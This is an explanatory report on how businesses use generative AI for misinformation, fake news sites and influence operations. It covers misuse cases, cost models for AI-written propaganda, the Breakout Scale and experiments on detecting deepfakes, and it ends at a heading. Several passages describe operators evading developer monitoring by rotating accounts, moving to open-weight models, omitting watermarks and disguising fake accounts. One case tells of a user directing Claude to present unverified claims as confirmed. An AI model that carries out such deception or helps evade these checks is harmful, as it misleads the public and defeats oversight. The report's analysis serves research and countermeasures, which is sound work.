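# Generative AI in the Business of Misinformation and Manipulation: Costs, Cases, Effects and Countermeasures

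## The claim, the companies involved and the basic terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from an instruction. Most companies that use it do so for ordinary work such as advertising copy or customer service. Some use it to mass-produce misleading articles, fake reviews, invented people and forged video. These include owners of websites funded by advertising, marketing agencies, firms that sell political influence, and fraud businesses. People who discuss this trade often treat three separate claims as one: that AI has made deception cheaper to produce, that companies now deploy it on an industrial scale, and that it changes what audiences believe or do.

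The claims need separate tests because none of them implies the next. A producer who saves money on writing may simply keep it, and still needs accounts, pages or sites with readers. Publishing more does not guarantee readers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the developer of the Claude models, describes a French advertising agency's network of fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little observable engagement. People can also read a message without changing their minds. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of American Twitter users in late 2017 who had interacted with accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian outfit whose staff posed as Americans online. The study found no substantial effect on their political attitudes. Yet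 in 2016 the same agency, without generative AI, had used Facebook to bring protesters and counter-protesters to an Islamic centre in Houston, so an operation can have an effect without cheap production.

"Effect" covers several outcomes. Goldstein and colleagues distinguish between persuading people, distracting them, and eroding their trust in information generally. A flood of irrelevant posts may persuade nobody but still help a sponsor bury a story, and an opinion survey would not detect that effect.

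### Terms and their borderline cases

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person who spreads it. It is also disinformation when someone spreads it in order to deceive. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, describes an AI-generated video that announced a military coup in France in December 2025. An African leader believed the video and sent it to President Macron, and so spread misinformation. Whether the maker produced disinformation depends on whether they meant to deceive, and the video alone is not enough to establish that.

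It is less clear what counts as disinformation when the content might be true. In one case that Anthropic links to Russian state media, Claude marked certain claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Presenting unverified claims as confirmed is deceptive even if some of them turn out to be correct.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it similarly, as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. Manipulation can use true statements. For example, a website might publish an accurate article under the name of a journalist who does not exist. Pen names are mostly harmless, but if one is used to make an automated site look like a newsroom with reporters, it deceives readers about who is speaking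 and who checked the facts. Anthropic found something similar at "Malaysia Pulse", a fake news outlet that rewrote legitimate Malaysian reporting and published it under fabricated bylines.

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion, usually with the sponsor hidden. Astroturfing is faking grassroots support for a product, person or policy. Goldstein and colleagues define influence operations by covert or deceptive conduct, whether or not the message is true. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also focuses on conduct with "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities. Judging conduct helps because a fact-checker who looks at posts one by one will miss an operation made of true posts. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) therefore treats the coordinated process, with its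 accounts, timing and amplification, as the thing to investigate.

Spam is repetitive, unsolicited material posted or sent in bulk, whatever its content. The label is harder to apply when many real people post similar messages. Twitter investigators, writing in a Carnegie Endowment collection (2022), described identifiable users who flooded the site with political messages. There was no evidence that anyone paid them, and some may have acted from patriotism. Their posts resembled spam, but suspending the users meant silencing people who also used their accounts sincerely.

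AI slop is low-quality AI-generated content published in bulk, whether or not it is false. Much of it is made to collect advertising money, but that motive does not determine its effects. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, notes accounts driven mainly by platform payments, as well as AI-generated imagery that steers users towards far-right and xenophobic material mixed with soft-core pornography.

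### How companies make the content

A text model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on enormous collections of text. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct fragment more likely. To use the trained model, a person types an instruction, called a prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which includes no check on whether the text is true. The choice of fragment is usually partly random, so one prompt can produce a hundred differently worded articles.

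Image models work on pixels. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) explain in *Industrialized Deception* that in a generative adversarial network, one network produces pictures while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new image, they start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt. Video models extend this method to a sequence of frames. A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not.

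Businesses usually automate their prompts. In rural Bangladesh, Anthropic found a person working alone with a script named "fake_news_3.py", which had Claude write fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts probably meant for another company's model. The output passed through cloud folders and was turned into audio and video, which a second script queued on YouTube. AI agents can automate more of the work. They are models connected to software that lets them carry out a series of actions, which may include running the accounts, without a prompt for each one.

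The operator in Bangladesh used a supervised commercial service. In this arrangement, the model stays on the developer's computers and customers reach it through a website or a software connection. The developer can log their requests, refuse them and close accounts. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. Users can also retrain it cheaply on a small set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Goldstein and colleagues describe a researcher who fine-tuned a downloadable model on posts from the forum 4chan, then posted more than 30,000 of its outputs there.

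Open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns* predicted that propagandists would probably turn to open alternatives even if developers restricted access to their best systems. Supervision of closed models is also imperfect, and the Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Developers can mark what their services produce with provenance data, which is signed information attached to a file that records how it was made and edited. They can also use a watermark, a signal inside the content that a matching detector can read. Someone running a downloaded model can often leave both out.

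### The chain of businesses

Between the model and the reader stand several kinds of company, each with its own source of income.

| Link | What it supplies | How it earns |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text, image, audio or video models | Subscriptions and charges per use; often nothing directly from a downloaded model |
| Tool seller | Software built on models, such as article rewriters, talking avatars and posting schedulers | Licences or monthly fees |
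| Content producer | Articles, videos, reviews, whole websites | Advertising, platform payments to creators, client fees, or the money of fraud victims |
| Account seller | Fake or hijacked accounts, likes, follows and views | A price per account or per batch |
| Advertising exchange | Automated sale of advertising space | A share of each sale |
| Platform | An audience, and a system that ranks what it sees | Advertising, part of which may go to creators |
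| Paying client | Money and a goal | Sales, votes or a policy decision, if the campaign works |

One company may occupy several links in the chain. An AI content farm is a website that publishes large amounts of AI-written material as if people had written it. It can earn all its revenue from programmatic advertising, which is automated buying in which the advertiser often does not choose the site, and so needs no client. In influence-as-a-service, a private firm runs the operation for paying clients. EDMO's *AI Slop* (2026) quotes the journalist Jack Brewster, who had expected AI's damage to fall on elections but now finds that it "has gone predominantly commercial".

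A company deceives when it hides who is speaking, invents people or opinions, or sells a product whose only use is to do these things. Content farms, sellers of fake followers and covert influence firms do this. Model developers, exchanges and platforms mostly supply services with honest uses, but they earn the same fee whether or not the customer is honest. Platforms' business models also reward reach and engagement over accuracy, Şimşek argues in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*. Advertisers have leverage over all of these companies. They spend more than $1 trillion a year worldwide, and their choices help decide which content gets made, according to a United Nations brief summarised in DevelopmentAid's *AI in advertising risks fuelling information crisis, UN warns* (2026).

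Advertising and marketing agencies are especially hard for AI developers to screen out. Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report came from such firms, which also did ordinary business. Goldstein and colleagues had foreseen that a check on the customer's identity would tend to let a marketing firm through, because it has good reasons to buy access to a model.

### What AI was expected to change

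That observation is part of a wider forecast by Goldstein and colleagues, who organised it around the disinformation researcher Camille François's categories of actors, behaviour and content.

- **Actors.** Cheaper writing attracts more, and more varied, propagandists. Hired firms that automate their writing gain an advantage over those that do not.
- **Behaviour.** Campaigns grow more easily, and costly tactics, such as trying a message on one platform before releasing it on others, become affordable. New tactics appear, among them chatbots that argue with targets one to one.
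- **Content.** Messages become more credible when the propagandist lacks the language or culture of the audience. They also become harder to discover, because investigators often catch campaigns by their copied and pasted text and a model can word every post differently.

Some evidence already supported the forecast in 2023. A medical student had submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early and freely downloadable model, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by citizens. In another experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators replied slightly less often to the GPT-3 emails on some topics, and the reply rates were indistinguishable on others.

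Most of these predictions concern cost and scale. Only the one about credibility directly concerns persuasion, and it doesn't cover how many people will see the message. Later experience fits the prediction about production. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the analytics company Graphika, found that AI-enabled campaigns had become faster and larger. The prediction about discovery holds at best for wording. The French agency's sites were discovered because they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another, from shared hosting.

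### A test of "industrial scale"

Loth and colleagues use "industrialized deception" for the automated production of misleading content, a definition that includes one person running a script. A stricter test has four parts. Volume means more output than the same staff could write by hand. Automation means that software takes material from instruction to publication without a person handling each item. Division of labour means that different people or firms write the content, supply the accounts and distribute the material. Repeat sale means that the same equipment serves several clients or keeps earning money from advertising.

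On the published evidence, none of the three operations meets all four conditions. The Bangladeshi operation meets the conditions of volume and automation, since it produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, largely by itself once set up. It had one worker and no known customer. The French agency's network also clearly meets both conditions, but Anthropic traced its roughly 70 sites to a single account. Anthropic inferred that the network had customers from the way its articles changed sides, but could not confirm who they were. A Turkish technology company sold access to a platform with about a thousand fake accounts and its own news outlet, which looks most like a product for repeat sale. Anthropic names no buyer and reports no evidence that the firm won the government contract it sought.

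A market can meet these conditions even when no single firm does. When many small content farms buy accounts from one set of companies and sell advertising space through another, they are dividing the labour with those companies, which is why counts of such sites matter. Loth and colleagues also argue that computing power has replaced human labour as the limit on campaigns. The Turkish platform suggests there are other limits, because its builders had to give each fake account a period of normal-looking activity before use and keep renewing its cookies and internet addresses to escape detection.

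### The Breakout Scale

Investigators commonly use the Breakout Scale to assess how far an operation has spread. Influence operations researcher Ben Nimmo introduced it in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* in 2020 and revised it in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. The rating depends on how many communities encounter the content and how many platforms they encounter it on.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
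|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that only retweet each other |
| Two | Several platforms without breaking out of the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, once influencers in four places picked it up in late 2020 |
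| Four | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media | The *Los Angeles Times* embedding two tweets by Russian trolls in 2017 |
| Five | Amplification by a celebrity or politician | Jeremy Corbyn presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked, before a British election |
| Six | A direct effect on policy or events, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by a pro-Indian operation |

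The 2020 version also placed any call for violence in Category Six. Long campaigns move up and down the scale. Secondary Infektion, for example, stayed in Category Two for years and reached Category Five once.

Nimmo's essay limits the scale to *potential* impact. An operation has to be seen to succeed, but it can reach many people and still fail. Anthropic goes further, calling the scale a way to "accurately evaluate the impact" of operations, and applies it loosely. It put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because they appeared on several channels across three platforms, but it found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts. Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires an operation to reach several communities, so Category Two would fit at least as well.

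The scale also ranks wide exposure above everything except a direct effect, which suits campaigns that seek a wide audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* objects that some operations work through relationships built over time or private conversations with a chatbot, and would score low even if they succeeded. The same is true of fraud, where a scam that takes all of one pensioner's savings may never rise above Category One.

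### What each kind of evidence can show

A cost calculation shows what a producer could save, but not whether anyone has saved it. Controlled experiments can establish that a text fools or persuades people who have been asked to read it, though on a real platform most people would scroll past it. Counts of websites and posts measure how much material is online, and are only as accurate as the detector used to find it. Case reports prove that something happened, and often how, but not how common it is. Tests of AI products record how a system responds to the prompts a tester chose. Simulations are even further from real conditions. *IO Factory* (2026), which runs whole influence campaigns on an artificial social platform, states that it does not estimate real-world persuasion. Field studies come closest to measuring effects on actual audiences, though they often lack a comparable group that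 did not see the material. Records of what rules and laws achieved have a similar weakness, because platforms and offenders change for other reasons at the same time.

The evidence is strongest that AI can produce manipulative content. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this evidence has grown since January 2025, while evidence that such content works in real-world settings remains limited. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* that good policy is extremely hard to develop without measuring such changes.

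Many of the best-placed observers also have something to sell or defend. Anthropic reports on misuse of its own product, selects the most notable cases and cannot follow an operation once the content is published. OpenAI is in the same position with ChatGPT, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform. Graphika's business is analysing online networks, and companies that sell detection gain when the threat looks large. Several of Goldstein's co-authors worked for AI developers. Brookings disclosed general funding from Google, Facebook and Twitter, and Nimmo had received data from Facebook. These interests don't make the findings false, but figures that outsiders can check deserve more weight. The operators' own figures deserve the least. According to its dashboard, the Turkish platform generated millions of views for one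 Malaysian official, but Anthropic could not verify this.

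## Cost calculations: how much cheaper misleading content has become

Before 2023, people who studied influence operations disagreed about whether generative AI would save propagandists money. Some expected machine-written text to be much cheaper than paid writers' work. Others pointed out that these writers already earned very little, and that someone would still have to check the output. Musser (2023) tried to settle the question in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* by comparing the cost of short social media posts that employees write with the cost of posts that a model drafts and employees review.

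### Musser's model of 2023

Musser estimated five inputs. Those for wages and writing speed come from public reporting on Russian troll farms.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $1.41 to $9.53 an hour | Job adverts and press reports, 2014 to 2022 |
| Posts a person writes | 5 to 25 an hour | Staff quotas in the same reports |
| Speed of reviewing compared with writing | 2 to 10 times faster | Studies of programmers using AI code suggestions |
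| Cost of generating one post | $0.0006 to $0.024 | Developers' prices in 2023, with a margin for running a model oneself |
| Cost of being caught by the developer | Half an hour to two hours of wages | Musser's assumption |

A sixth quantity, reliability, is the share of drafts that a propagandist can use, either as they are or after a light edit. Musser did not assign it a value and instead asked how high it has to be.

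Because the input ranges are wide, Musser drew 10,000 random combinations and calculated the costs for each. A human-written post cost 44 cents on average, and AI became cheaper once about 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval: 12% to 51%). With 75% usable, a simulated campaign of ten million tweets saved about $3 million, roughly two-thirds of its writing costs, though the interval ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million. According to the abstract, the largest saving, with a highly reliable model, is about 70%. Most of the remaining cost is the reviewers' wages.

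When the developer of a hosted model closes an account for misuse, the propagandist loses some working time. If human writers were the only alternative, the developer would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make a 75%-reliable model not worth using. But a propagandist who can download an open model 90% as reliable as the hosted one will switch to it when the developer catches roughly 0.2% of outputs. At that point, monitoring has added less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million tweets, and catching more outputs adds nothing because the propagandist has already switched. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, Musser's summary for general readers, therefore predicts that effective monitoring will push propagandists towards open models.

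Musser also estimated how large a campaign must be before fine-tuning or training its own model saves money. Spending $600 to fine-tune an open model was worthwhile for any campaign above roughly 130,000 posts. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million was worthwhile only above about 410 million posts. By one estimate, the Chinese government fabricates 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them, so no single office would recover the cost of training a model.

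These results are for 2023, and some of the inputs have changed a great deal since. Musser used a GPT-4 price of $60 per million tokens (word fragments). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.50 per million output tokens, so a post of 40 tokens, Musser's standard length, costs 1/120 as much to generate. Open models have also improved, which further weakens monitoring.

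However, Musser's ranges imply that even free generation would lower the average break-even point only from about 25% to 20%, because reviewing is most of the cost. The figures for wages, quotas and reviewing speed matter more, and they still rest on data from a few Russian workplaces and from programmers.

Musser also doubted that propagandists always look for the cheapest method and suspected that many would choose the easiest one to adopt. The case of the Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 accounts on a supervised service fits that suspicion better than it fits the cost calculation.

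### A simpler calculation

To express the same reasoning in symbols, let *w* be the hourly wage, *h* the hours a person needs to write one item, and *r* the hours needed to review a draft. Let *c* be the cost of generating a draft and *p* the share of drafts that are usable.

A human-written item costs *w·h*. Each AI draft costs *c + w·r*, since somebody has to read it whether or not it is any good. If only a share *p* is usable, the producer needs 1/*p* drafts on average for each item published, so a usable item costs (*c + w·r*)/*p*. AI is cheaper when

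*p* > (*c + w·r*) / (*w·h*).

When generation costs almost nothing, the right-hand side is close to *r/h*. If reviewing takes a tenth as long as writing, the model needs to succeed only about one time in ten.

This example uses 8,913 articles, the number the French agency's network produced. The inputs are a wage of $10 an hour, 30 minutes to write an article, three minutes to review one, two cents to generate a draft, and 80% of drafts usable. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of what the agency spent.

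- **Written by people:** 8,913 × $5.00 = about $44,600.
- **Generated and reviewed:** 8,913 × ($0.02 + $0.50)/0.8 = about $5,800.
- **Generated and published unread:** 8,913 × $0.02 = about $180.

AI breaks even here at a reliability of 10.4%, and with review it saves 87%. Review accounts for about $5,570 of the $5,800 cost. The $180 covers unreviewed articles, including the fifth that a reviewer would have rejected.

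The percentage saved hardly depends on the wage. Even at $2 an hour, human writers would cost $8,900 and reviewed AI about $1,340, a saving of 85%. The time each job takes matters much more. If reviewers need 15 minutes because they check facts, the cost of AI rises to about $28,100 and the saving falls to 37%. If human writers spend only five minutes copying and lightly altering another site's article, they would cost $7,400, and reviewed AI would save 22%. Musser points out that troll farms, whose staff paste the same text repeatedly, may gain more from varied wording than from lower costs.

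### The calculation with current prices

Two cents per draft was a guess, but published prices allow a better estimate. Suppose the model rewrites one web page as an article of about 750 words. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, and the article would be roughly 1,000. The high-end price comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's product page for its most capable model. The other inputs in the table are unchanged.

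| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One draft | 8,913 drafts, unread | 8,913 usable articles, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00075 | $7 | $5,580 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.015 | $134 | $5,740 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.03 | $267 | $5,900 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.06 | $535 | $6,240 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.075 | $668 | $6,410 |

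Anthropic halves its prices for customers who can wait for their results, which would bring the cheapest unread version to about $3.30. Models that write out their reasoning before answering use more tokens, so they would cost more than the table shows.

A draft from the most expensive model costs a hundred times as much as one from the cheapest, but the total cost differs by only 15% once review is included. A producer who employs reviewers can therefore justify paying for a better model if its drafts waste less of the reviewers' time. GPT-6 Astra would match Haiku 5.5 on cost if 92% of its drafts were usable instead of 80%. Producers who publish everything without reading it don't have this reason to pay more.

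Prices have fallen much less at the top of the market. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, a fifth below the previous version but only a third below GPT-4's price in 2023. Buyers at that level now get a far more capable model for a similar price. The very large savings are on cheap models that are good enough for routine text.

### Running a campaign on one's own machines

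A producer who downloads a model pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the RAND research institute, estimated how much computing power it would take to reproduce several past campaigns with downloaded models. Puri also collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given modest score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

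One of the campaigns used a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts to post about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. Puri assumed 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written over 15 to 30 days by models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. He measured how much work a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, had to do to run small models, and scaled the result up. He then multiplied his upper estimate by ten to allow for tasks he had not considered. Even then, ten V100s would have been enough for this campaign or any of the others he examined, and he put their price on eBay at "mere thousands of dollars".

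Generating the whole campaign with Haiku 5.5, a hosted model, would take 2.5 to 10 million output tokens and cost $1.25 to $5. At Musser's average of 44 cents a post, paying people to write the 65,000 messages would have cost about $28,600.

Puri acknowledges that models of this size have not been fully proven capable of carrying out such campaigns. His calculation also leaves out the 13,000 accounts. In another case he examined, criminals impersonated Ubiquiti employees and took more than $46 million. He assumed that the attackers already had access to the corporate email accounts they needed. Writing 10,000 emails takes little computing power, but breaking into the accounts may have been the difficult part. Puri describes the Brexit network as "thought to have influenced" a major political event, but his simulation reproduces only its volume of text.

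Whether small models write well enough partly depends on *p*. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested four of them on ordinary hardware, including one built into the Chrome browser. Each model played eight political personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right commenter, and each persona replied to 180 discussions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In one version the persona answered the original post, and in the other it argued with the comment that had changed the poster's mind. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. Every model averaged slightly above 4 out of 5 for keeping to the persona, and the choice of persona affected the results more than the choice of model. The share of extreme replies from the far-left and far-right personas was 42–64%, depending on the model, when they answered the post, and 69–85% when they argued with the comment.

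A version of one of the four language models under test assigned all these scores. Olejnik used no human raters and did not measure persuasion. His figures also show how much *p* depends on the producer's standards. When the personas answered the original post, only 3% to 25% of replies came within 20% of the requested length. A propagandist who required that length would discard most of the replies and might save no money compared with hiring writers.

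Automatic grading could reduce the largest cost of producing reviewed articles, though, which is the human reviewer's time. Olejnik ran ten separate checks on every reply. If each check uses 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, ten checks cost a tenth of a cent at Haiku 5.5's prices, compared with 50 cents for three minutes of a person's time. If software can do the reviewer's job acceptably, the cost of 8,913 articles falls from thousands of dollars to tens of dollars. Olejnik considers this feasible now, but agreement between two language models is weak evidence that a human editor would accept the result.

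### Images, voices and video

The formula works for other media too. AI is cheaper than human work as long as one attempt costs less than *w*(*p·h − r*), so a producer should pay no more than that per attempt.

Suppose that a designer on $10 an hour needs an hour to make a convincing fake photograph, a reviewer on the same wage needs three minutes to judge a generated one, and half the generated images are usable. Generation is then cheaper than hiring the designer as long as each attempt costs less than $4.50, before review. The actual cost is probably far lower. One of Puri's cases involved generating about 100,000 fake nude images, well within the capacity of his ten chips. If such a machine cost $5,000 and were worthless afterwards, each image would cost five cents plus electricity. With review, a usable image would cost $1.10 plus electricity, compared with $10 for the designer's. Musser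 notes that reviewing an image might include touching it up. If a designer spends 20 minutes reviewing and touching up every attempt, the cost of a usable image rises to $6.77, and much of the saving disappears.

AI saves phone fraudsters the wages of human callers. A ten-minute call costs $1.67 in wages at $10 an hour, and a person can make only one at a time. Puri simulated a system that transcribes what the victim says, writes a reply and speaks it in a cloned voice within one or two seconds, and found that ordinary hardware could run this too. He did not count the work of adapting the model to a particular person's voice, which some schemes require. Few people could imitate a victim's daughter, so for that kind of call there is hardly any human wage to compare with the cost of AI. A percentage saving would not measure AI's effect in such cases, because it makes a new kind of fraud possible.

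Whether AI makes a misleading video cheaper depends on how the producer would otherwise have made it. Suppose a staged clip takes ten hours of work at $10 an hour, only one in five generated attempts is usable, and each attempt takes 15 minutes to check. AI is then cheaper as long as each attempt costs less than $17.50. But a propagandist who only wants footage of an explosion can put a false caption on an old clip in ten minutes. Checking five generated attempts takes 75 minutes, so AI costs more in that case even if generating the video is free.

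### Costs that AI does not remove

All of these calculations cover only the cost of producing content. Goldstein and colleagues list the means of distributing it as a separate requirement, along with an audience susceptible to the message. A producer needs accounts to post from, phone numbers to register them, and proxies, which are relay computers that keep the accounts from appearing to come from one place. Many producers also pay for advertising or pay influencers to spread the message. Musser excluded these expenses, assuming that an existing propaganda outlet had already paid them, and noted that maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than producing the content.

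One private influence firm bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked, so each working account cost about ten times the advertised price. Platforms also keep removing accounts, so buying them is a recurring expense.

If content makes up a share *s* of a campaign's original budget and AI cuts the cost of that content by a fraction *g*, the total budget falls by a fraction *s × g*. The table uses *g* = 0.87, the saving from the worked example.

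| Content as a share of the original budget | Saving on the whole campaign | Saving if content were free |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 90% |
| 50% | 44% | 50% |
| 20% | 17% | 20% |
| 5% | 4% | 5% |

Suppose that the 8,913 articles belonged to a campaign that spent another $400,000 on accounts, advertising and staff. AI with review would cut the total cost by about 9%, from $444,600 to $405,800. Content would then be 1.4% of the budget, so further falls in model prices would make almost no difference to the total. Little public evidence shows where real campaigns fall in this table. Musser cites government contracts showing that states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020, but the total does not show how much was spent on writing.

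An advertising-funded content farm is probably near the top of the table, since it needs no fake accounts if search engines and recommendation systems send it readers. Lower writing costs change which articles are worth publishing. If a page earns $2 per thousand views, again an illustrative figure, an article that costs $5 to write needs 2,500 views to break even. At 65 cents it needs 325 views, and at two cents it needs ten. A site with almost no readers per article can then be profitable if it publishes enough of them, and neither the owner nor the advertisers need readers to believe the content.

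AI may also reduce some distribution costs. Olejnik describes a system in which agents remember each persona's biography, decide when to post, and operate the accounts through a browser. He argues that the remaining obstacle is the work of combining these parts. Such a system would save on staff who run accounts by hand, but the operator would still have to buy phone numbers and replace banned accounts. Olejnik's own experiment was offline and used no accounts.

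*IO Factory*, on which Olejnik also worked, puts agents of this kind on a simulated platform. In its main experiments, 1,000 AI operators tried to influence 10,000 AI "civilians". A single larger run, with 10,000 operators and 100,000 civilians, tested only whether the software could work at that scale. An open model with 31 billion parameters wrote the posts, chose each agent's actions and judged how persuasive the posts were. The researchers ran each main experiment 13 times, each time comparing the population with an otherwise identical one that had no operators. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34.

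A formula that the researchers wrote in advance produces these movements. It multiplies the judged persuasiveness of a post by the civilian's trust in its source and several other factors, so the size of the effect depends on the values they chose. The experiment shows that software can coordinate a campaign of this size from planning to evaluation, but it does not estimate the cost. Its conditions also favor the operators, who make up one in eleven of the accounts, receive those accounts from the simulator, and face no platform moderation, which the researchers leave to future work. About half of the civilians had some recorded interaction involving an operator, a reach that a real campaign would have to pay for or earn.

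## Controlled experiments: whether people recognise synthetic content and are persuaded by it

Synthetic content is useful to a deceiver if people take it for genuine or if it changes their minds. Either can happen without the other. A reader may recognise that an article is machine-written and still accept its argument, and a viewer may take a forged video for real footage without changing their opinion. Researchers have mostly tested recognition and persuasion separately, in experiments where they decide who sees which content.

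### Telling synthetic content from real

Most recognition tests show people a mix of real and AI-made items and ask them which are which. With equal numbers of each, someone guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

*Synthetic Realities* (2026) tested whether 87 people could tell AI-generated video from real footage. They judged 36 clips, half of them real and the rest divided equally among three AI methods. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips that animated a still picture, 49% of those that extended footage beyond its original frame, and 43% of those made from a written description, which is worse than guessing. They labelled 64% of the real clips correctly, so their overall accuracy was about 60%. These figures imply that viewers called only about 47% of all the clips AI-generated, although the abstract mentions a bias towards assuming that clips were synthetic.

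An accuracy of 60% would not help viewers much on a social media feed where few clips are AI-generated. If one clip in twenty were synthetic, a viewer with the error rates in this study would suspect 37% of all clips, and only 8% of those would be synthetic.

Deepfakes of famous politicians were easier to spot, at least with older technology. In the 2024 study *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, participants recognised 83% of fabricated videos of presidents that used a voice actor and 72% of those that used computer-generated speech. Guessing would again have given 50%.

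Listeners in *Warning*, a 2023 study of speech deepfakes, misjudged about a quarter of the clips, compared with the half expected from guessing. Hearing examples beforehand barely helped, but pooling answers did. The listeners' average score ranked a fake clip as more suspicious than a real one about 95% of the time. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) makes a similar case for a Reddit forum whose members examine suspect media together.

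The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two results that look much worse. People mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases, and after a five-minute conversation they judged text from OpenAI's GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time. Random guessing would produce these errors 50% of the time. However, both figures measure only how often people accepted fakes. Judging whether they could tell the difference also requires knowing how often they accepted real voices and real people.

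Participants in *Is this real?* scored near chance (50%) on still images of faces and leaned towards answering "real". Synthetic faces can seem more trustworthy than real ones, according to earlier work reviewed in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media*.

The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) covers several studies in which specialists could not identify AI-written text. Some are tiny, such as one that asked six athletes and coaches about half-marathon training plans and another that asked eight surgeons about application essays. In a larger study, 63 university lecturers judged academic passages and recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Loth and colleagues report accuracy close to chance for some styles of news. Their more suspicious participants were no more accurate, and prolonged exposure lowered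 the detection of fakes by 10.2 percentage points.

Summaries of the wider literature differ slightly. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large cross-country study in which people often scored at or below chance on images, audio and text. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) says people in similar studies did slightly better than guessing. Either way, a company does not need to be especially careful to pass off synthetic content as human work.

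These tests can make fakes easier or harder to spot than they are in ordinary browsing. Researchers warn participants that some items are fake and ask them to look closely, which does not happen on a social media feed. But they also remove clues that a real user might have, such as the account's history or a comment from someone who has recognised the trick. Most of these experiments also do not test whether a fraudster's cloned voice can fool someone who knows the real person during a conversation.

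### Persuasion by written messages

Asking readers how persuasive they find a message is easier than measuring whether it changes their minds, but *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people may think more highly of a message without changing their attitude. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* used ratings and also asked participants how much they would donate. Participants gave higher ratings to AI-written appeals that matched their political ideology. Those who were one standard deviation more liberal offered about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician whose appeal used liberal rather than conservative arguments.

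Experiments that measure attitudes before and after a message find modest changes. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI-written arguments moved people 2.5 to 4 percentage points on the attitude scale, away from their initial positions. Neither tailoring the text to the reader nor letting the reader talk with the model was demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic message.

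AI messages also don't seem to be more persuasive than human ones on average. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had similar effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on people's stated intentions. The experiments covered many kinds of communication, so the average is weak evidence about propaganda in particular. But if AI text is about as persuasive as human text, a company that switches to AI gains mainly from the lower cost.

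Personalisation might change that, because a model can write a different message for every reader. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reported four studies of political adverts tailored to personality and warned of a scalable "manipulation machine" that would need no human input. Much larger experiments have since measured how much personal information adds to persuasion.

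### What makes a chatbot persuasive

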